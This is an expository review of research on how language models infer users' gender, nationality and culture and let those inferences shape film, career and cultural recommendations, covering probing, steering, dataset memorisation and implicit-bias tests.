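A model may never use the information that a probe finds. Steering tests whether the information can affect the output. The researcher chooses a vector, v, that represents an attribute, and adds a multiple of it to the activations, h, while the model generates its answer:

h′ = h + αv

The vector can be the probe's weights, or the average difference between activations with and without the attribute. The number α sets the strength. The prompt stays the same, so a change in the answer must come from the change in activations.

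Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked models to guess whether a user's parents came from France or Nigeria. Steering along the race direction moved the answers from one country to the other. Steering along the gender direction changed guesses between the names Luna and Max, and steering along the class direction changed guesses between Manhattan and the South Bronx.

They did not steer career advice, so their evidence there is less direct. GPT-OSS and GPT-5 had to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one for a user whose stored memory mentioned a sport. GPT-5 chose the male job 82.7% of the time when the sport was one that models associate with men. For sports associated with women, it chose the male job 62.5% of the time according to the text, but a chart caption suggests that 62.5% is the share of stereotypical choices, which would be female jobs. GPT-5 therefore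 chose the male job either about 20 or about 45 percentage points more often when the sport was associated with men.

In both cases the sport affected the advice, but inferred gender may not be the reason. A sport can also suggest that a user is strong or likes teamwork, and the researchers could not probe GPT-5 because its activations are not public. When users stated their gender instead, GPT-5 declined to choose more than 98% of the time. In a separate test that was closer to ordinary recommendations, GPT-OSS suggested dance and zumba about twice as often to users with female names, and jiu-jitsu and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with male names.

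Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct a model's assumptions by steering. Steering towards the user's stated identity worked well when the user had discussed interests stereotypical of another. If the user hadn't stated an identity, steering towards "no information" generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It may be easier to replace one assumption with another than to remove it.

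Steering has its own confounds. A vector for "woman" may also include anything else that set women apart in the training examples. Very strong steering degrades the model's output, and in this study it eventually reduced answers to only the group's name. An effect at high strength shows that the activations can change an answer, but not how much they normally do. A random vector of the same size would be a useful control, like the house number in the placebo prompts.

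### Knowing a local fact and using it

If a model recommends nothing Korean to a user who writes in Korean, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. GPT-4o did the latter when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. Pumpkins are mostly green in Japan, but it answered "orange", then "green" when the question specified Japan.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* measured the gap between English questions that named the country and local-language questions that didn't. Each question had one American answer and one local answer. Smaller models had larger gaps. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B.

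The researchers then steered Gemma 2 9B with the average difference between its activations for prompts that included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and prompts that didn't. The table shows how often the model gave the local answer.

| Questions | Country not named | Country not named, with steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100% |
| First names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
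| Questions written by OpenAI's o1 | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| An existing culture quiz | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

Steering cannot teach the model which cities are in Turkey, so the improvement on cities must come from knowledge it already had. Steering helped much less on the other questions. One option was always American, but the researchers found a similar improvement when every option came from a different culture, which suggests the vector meant more than "not American". In open-ended stories, steering produced less stereotyped and more varied results than naming the country did. A prompt that states a nationality may therefore make the model's knowledge of that country look narrower than it is.

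Steering works better for some countries than for others. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared stories from a steered Gemma 2 9B with stories from prompts that stated the user's country. Two other models judged which story was more faithful to the culture. For Thailand, steering won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost three, but for Egypt it won five and lost 11. These results probably overstate the benefit of steering, because Khanuja and colleagues chose each country's steering strength partly by whether it scored higher than the stated-country prompt.

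*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) reports a much wider gap in 18 open models. The study covered 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten cultures. A probe identified a figure's culture 79% of the time on average. The models picked the right name from ten options 67% of the time, but produced it without options only 26% of the time. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural knowledge but fail to turn it into output.

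The three tasks are not equivalent, though. The probe reads activations for a prompt that already contains the name, and a classifier given only the name's spelling could identify the culture about 60% of the time. When the model answers without options, it has to recall the name from the culture and the role. Someone may recognise Perun as a Slavic god without being able to name one. Part of the gap may therefore be the ordinary difference between recognition and recall. The reversed test differs from a recommendation list in the same way.

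### When a false claim overrides knowledge

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries. In one, a host in Indonesia receives a wrapped present and should put it aside to open later. When choosing between two options, the models picked the right behaviour 76% to 87% of the time if the prompt named the country and 70% to 78% of the time if it didn't, so much of that accuracy did not depend on knowing the country. When asked for free advice with the country named, they recommended the right behaviour only 58% to 75% of the time.

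Naming the United States changed the models' activations less than naming any other country did. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This supports the idea that a prompt without a country already works much like one that names the United States.

The researchers also added false claims, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. The share of correct free advice fell to 18% for Llama 3.1 8B, 16% for Gemma 3 12B and 43% for Qwen 3.5 27B. To test whether the false claim had erased the knowledge, Arif and colleagues stopped the model from drawing on the claim's words while it answered. In cases that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone, its share of correct answers rose from 25.5% to 88.9%. Gemma's share rose from 17.6% to 85.7%, which showed that the knowledge was still available in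 both models but the claim had overridden it.

How the prompt presented the claim affected the models' answers more than whether the claim was true. All three models gave correct advice less than 8% of the time when the prompt cited a guide to local customs, and 43% to 91% of the time when the user expressed doubt about the claim. An outdated web page about what Koreans watch could distort film recommendations in the same way, even if the model had better information.

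### The largest models

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, so all of these experiments used open models, none with more than 35 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the largest models, because size makes a difference even within this range. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 4 models, the share of mythological names chosen correctly from ten options rose from 41% to 95%, while the share produced without options rose only from 27% to 43%. Qwen resisted false claims better than the two smaller models, but it comes from a different developer, so size may not be the reason.

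Post-training can also change how a model uses what it has inferred. GPT-5's refusals to give career advice by gender are one sign of this, and GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when no country was named. A larger model might contain the same associations between items and groups but use them only for some requests, or use them more skilfully.

Outside researchers can test closed models by comparing prompts with and without the country, or by comparing multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones. They would need the developer's help to find out whether an inferred nationality changes a film list. None of these studies steered a list of films or songs, even in open models. A first experiment could give an open model a neutral film request, steer it towards "Korean" and count the Korean films, then repeat the request with a random vector of the same size.

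## What a recommendation list can and cannot show about a model

Most researchers cannot inspect the activations of the models most people use, so they usually infer a model's associations from its lists. If the list for Korean users differs from the neutral list, they conclude that naming the group changed the items' probabilities, and that the model intrinsically tends to link those items with Koreans. But a list is a poor measure of how much the probabilities changed, and probabilities can change for reasons that have little to do with Koreans' tastes.

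### How a list hides the size of a change

Suppose there are four films, and two models that always recommend the two films with the highest probabilities.

| Model and prompt | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, neutral | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 | A, B |
| Model X, Korean user | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A, B |
| Model Y, neutral | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.245 | A, B |
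| Model Y, Korean user | 0.26 | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.245 | A, C |

Model X gives both users the same list, so the overlap divergence is zero, but film C has become 21 times less likely and 39% of the total probability has moved to films A and B. Model Y's lists share one film out of three, which gives a divergence of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, although only 0.5% of the probability has moved. Comparing only the lists makes the association look stronger in model Y, even though the shift in model X is 78 times as large.

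Saha and Choudhury set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero. Their models therefore gave the most probable answer each time, and repeating a prompt would have revealed almost nothing about how probable each possible answer was.

At a higher temperature, repeating the prompts helps. Suppose each model draws one film according to the probabilities in the table, then a second from the remaining three. Model X would recommend A and B in about 25% of neutral runs and 94% of runs for a Korean user. For model Y, the figures would be 17.5% and 17.0%. A researcher would need about 70,000 runs of each prompt to have a 50% chance of detecting that difference.

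The measured association depends on the sampling temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns a 60–40 preference into 69–31. Two studies of the same model can therefore report associations of different strengths if they use different temperatures.

Reading a model's probabilities directly avoids having to repeat the prompt, but models assign probabilities to fragments of text rather than to films. The probability of a title is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, and it changes with the titles already on the list. The first fragment is often not enough to identify a film, because many titles begin with "The". Developers of closed models also tend to reveal few of these probabilities, if any.

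Accurate probabilities would show how much naming a group changed a model's choices, but not why. Popularity, wording and the choice of cue could all contribute. The model may also have treated the attribute as a request for matching items, recalled a public dataset, or expressed an association that later training suppresses only when the model is asked about it directly.

### The attribute as a request

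People usually mention details they think are relevant, so "I'm Korean" in a request for films can mean "recommend something suitable for a Korean". A model trained to be helpful may respond to that implied request. To do so, it must associate Koreans with particular films, but that association could come from knowledge of where films come from rather than an assumption about what Koreans enjoy.

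Kantharuban and colleagues raise this objection to earlier tests with stated attributes. They reasoned that a model that tailors its recommendations only on request should respond to explicit statements and ignore hints. In their results, references to clubs or hobbies also changed the recommendations, so an implied request can't be the whole explanation. It could still explain why explicit statements had larger effects, particularly since the statements in their prompts began with "Keep in mind that". Statements could also have larger effects because they leave less doubt about the user's race than a hobby does.

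A researcher could separate these explanations by always stating the nationality and changing only whether the user seems to want it used. In one conversation, the user might ask for help renewing a Korean passport and later ask for films. In another, the user might say "I'm Korean, but recommend what you would recommend to anyone". If the model uses nationality only when the user seems to want it used, both lists should be close to the neutral list. The instruction to ignore nationality would need its own baseline, because the words "what you would recommend to anyone" could by themselves push the list towards famous films.

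### Recalling a public dataset

MovieLens is public, so a model trained on its files might predict what male clerks watch from memorized records of what the male clerks in the dataset watched.

Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) tested nine models for such recall in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* They showed each model a few worked examples, then gave it a film's or user's number from the dataset and asked for the matching record. They also asked for the next film a user had rated. The table shows the share of correct answers for the three models that Saha and Choudhury used.

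| Model | Film titles | User profiles | User's next film |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 13.3% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 13.6% | 3.8% |

GPT-4o recalled film titles from their numbers. Those numbers are arbitrary, so it must have seen the list of films or a copy of it. But titles alone don't show who watched each film. GPT-4o recalled almost ten times as many titles as GPT-4o mini, yet its predictions for demographic groups were only slightly better.

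The evidence that models memorised users and their ratings is contradictory. The 2025 study reported that two small Llama models recalled 11% and 13% of user profiles. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used a program to search for better prompts for the same two models. Recall of film records rose to as much as 18% and 26%, but recall of user profiles and ratings stayed below 0.1%. Colacicco and colleagues attribute the low recall to the way models split numbers into fragments, but the same problem applied to the 2025 study.

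Another test found that models recalled almost nothing about individual users' viewing. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, gave models all of a MovieLens user's films except the last and asked them to name it. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right about 0.03% of the time, Mistral 0.18% and the larger GPT-OSS model 0.22%. A random guess among the roughly 3,700 rated films would also be right about 0.03% of the time, and guessing only famous films would probably do better.

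Di Palma and colleagues also found that models that recalled more of the dataset tended to recommend better. For 69% of users, GPT-4o's top ten included a film the user had rated, compared with 23% for the best traditional system. But larger models generally recall more and perform better at many tasks, so the recall may not be what improves the recommendations. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which recalled the fewest user profiles and ratings of all nine models but recommended better than every other Llama model, including one almost six times its size.

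Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, tested the effect of exposure by training a small model on a mixture that included a tenth of MovieLens. They built seven kinds of recommender on the model and compared each with a version not trained on the mixture. Accuracy rose by 4% to 8% in four and fell by 5% to 22% in the other three. The largest fall was in the recommender that simply prompts the model, the one most like a demographic test. However, six-sevenths of the mixture came from unrelated datasets, and the researchers found that such data usually lowers accuracy. Training on MovieLens data alone might therefore have raised accuracy.

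Saha and Choudhury scored the models on records from a published dataset, which don't change. This weakens their argument that changes in people's preferences prevent models from successfully predicting behaviour through memory.

The simplest way to control for recall of the dataset is to use viewing records that are private or newer than the model's training data. MovieLens can also be used to test for recall, because some of its demographic groups are so small that a few enthusiasts can make an obscure film look typical of, say, retired women. A model that recalls the dataset should reproduce such oddities, while one with only general knowledge should miss them. A model that recalled MovieLens perfectly would still associate women with the films women rated there, but its score would be poor evidence that it could predict the tastes of other women.

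### Direct and indirect answers

After training a model on a large body of text, developers train it further, partly to stop it from expressing prejudice. This later training may change how the model answers questions about a group without changing what it associates with that group.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still show bias in indirect ones. A post on a statistics blog, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), quotes one of the study's prompts, which tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each word in a list that includes "home", "wedding" and "management". Models tended to associate women with the home and men with the office, and these associations predicted their related decisions. The researchers adapted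 the task from the Implicit Association Test. The study's preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), says they replaced the test's pictures of faces with words such as "black" and "white".

Asking a model to recommend films tests its associations with gender indirectly, without asking it what women like. A model could reject the claim that women prefer romantic films and still recommend more of them to women, so its denial is weak evidence that it lacks the association. Training could also suppress the association in film lists, so identical lists for men and women wouldn't show that the model lacks it.

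The gap between direct and indirect answers could come from suppression, but the two kinds of question also measure different things. Someone can know that people often connect weddings with women and still reject the idea that women belong at home. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a long debate about what the human test measures. On one view, the associations come from statistical patterns in people's surroundings rather than deep-seated prejudice. Direct and indirect measures are only weakly related in people too, even though nobody trained people to hide their associations as developers train models to do.

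The word task may also exaggerate weak associations. If a model assigns "Julia" a probability of 51% and "Ben" 49%, it will write "Julia" every time if it always gives the most probable answer.

Researchers have compared the two kinds of answer within a single model. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), the model completes an association task and then assesses its own answers, so both measures concern the same groups. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its associations when asked a follow-up question. A model can therefore criticise a stereotype it has just reproduced, but this doesn't show that later training caused the difference between the two answers.

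The best way to test for suppression is to compare a model before and after its later training. If the training only suppresses the association, the direct answers should change while the indirect ones stay much the same. Several open models are available in both versions. The earlier version may not follow instructions, but a researcher could give both a text to complete, such as "Films that Ji-woo, a student from Seoul, loved this year:".

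### Whether the association is accurate

Telling an accurate association from a stereotype requires evidence from people. Two recent studies collected some, though neither tested recommendations for demographic groups.

*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models emphasise what people consider important in their own culture. It used a survey in which people in nine countries named the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" that mattered most, and a model sorted their answers into 11 themes. Buildings and other physical places accounted for 45% of the themes on average, and customs for 14%. Food ranged from 1.4% in India to 14.3% in France. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each wrote 425 texts about every country, and the researchers compared the themes in those texts with those in the survey answers.

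The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less well GPT-4o and Claude matched its people's priorities, while Gemini showed no clear trend. All three models covered the themes much more evenly than people did. The researchers compare this to how a tourist sees a country, noticing everything on display but missing what matters to residents.

The scoring may partly explain the even coverage. A text counted once for every theme it mentioned, however briefly, and long texts mention many themes, whereas one Brazilian's entire survey answer was "accents". People and models also answered different questions, as the researchers acknowledge, because the models' prompts imitated ordinary requests, such as those from travellers. Giving the models the survey question and limiting them to one sentence would be a fairer comparison.

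The errors of any two models had a correlation of about 0.97, and MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias and that switching between them would hardly help. But each error is the model's share for a theme minus people's share, so every model's errors depend on the same numbers, such as people's 45% for buildings. If three unrelated programs gave every theme an equal share, with random variation of about two percentage points, their errors would also have a correlation of about 0.97.

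What people value in their culture may differ from what they watch. Someone who names shrines as the most important part of Japanese culture may mostly watch American films. Poor agreement with the survey therefore doesn't show that a model's film associations are wrong.

*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people recognised their own tastes in descriptions written by language models. Three models described the tastes of 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer, based on 15 tracks that each employee had played often. Each employee rated 12 descriptions of their own taste and five of other people's, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave higher ratings to the descriptions of their own taste, so the models had captured something about them as individuals.

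Listeners with narrow tastes gave the descriptions higher ratings, perhaps because 15 tracks represent such tastes well. After allowing for listeners' age and usual tastes, the researchers found that a larger share of rap lowered the ratings for all three models, while a larger share of metal raised them. The models may describe rap more crudely, but inaccurate genre labels could also explain the result, and the sample was small, at 64 colleagues.

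These prompts contained listening histories and no demographic details, so the study is only indirect evidence about stereotypes. It does show that the accuracy of a description depends on how it is measured. The ratings were only weakly related to how well a description predicted other tracks the person had played, and for DeepSeek-R1 the two were unrelated. A model could therefore predict what Koreans play without describing their tastes in a way they would recognise.

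### Accurate averages and individual users

Even an accurate group average can predict individual preferences poorly. Suppose 60 out of 100 women on a streaming service prefer romantic films and 40 prefer horror. A list of 12 romantic and 8 horror films matches the group's proportions exactly, but it gives the first group only 12 films of the kind they prefer and the second only 8, an average of 10.4 per woman. If all 20 films are romantic, the average rises to 12, but the 40 women who prefer horror get no horror films. A recommender designed to maximize this average will therefore produce the more stereotyped list.

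Real differences between groups are often smaller than those in a model's recommendations. In the American arts survey described earlier, for every 100 people in each group, there were about 11 more fans of Broadway musicals among women than among comparable men. That difference is too small to justify recommending musicals to all women. Saha and Choudhury warn against reading their work as evidence that people from the same demographic group behave alike.

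### When tailoring helps and when it harms

Using a group's average is most defensible when the user wants it, the attribute matters to the request and the model has no better information. Someone in Seoul who asks what is on at the cinema needs an answer about Korea. If the same person asks for a good thriller, nationality is a much weaker clue, and asking which films they have enjoyed would probably help more.

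Tailoring does more harm when the decision is important and the user can't see what the model left out, as when it recommends five neighbourhoods to a graduate. Users also may not have consented to an assistant using their past conversations. Kantharuban and colleagues note that ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default, and that users had to read through its stored memories to find out what it had saved about their identity. They reject personalisation as an excuse for bias and want users to control how a model uses their identity.

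Ignoring identity can also fail users, so it matters a lot whether the model drops its initial guess when it has more information about the user. Saha and Choudhury describe personalisation as starting with a broad assumption about someone's background and refining it as the person makes choices.

An assumption about taste based on gender should quickly matter less as a model learns what the user chooses. Suppose 40% of women and 60% of men prefer horror, and that people who prefer horror choose a horror film from a mixed selection 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 30% of the time. After a user chooses three horror films in a row, the probability that the user prefers horror is 93% for a woman and 97% for a man, so the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to four. A researcher could give a model the same three films for a female and a male user and compare the amount of horror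 on the two lists. If the lists differed almost as much as they did without the films, the model would be relying on the user's gender despite much better evidence of the user's taste.
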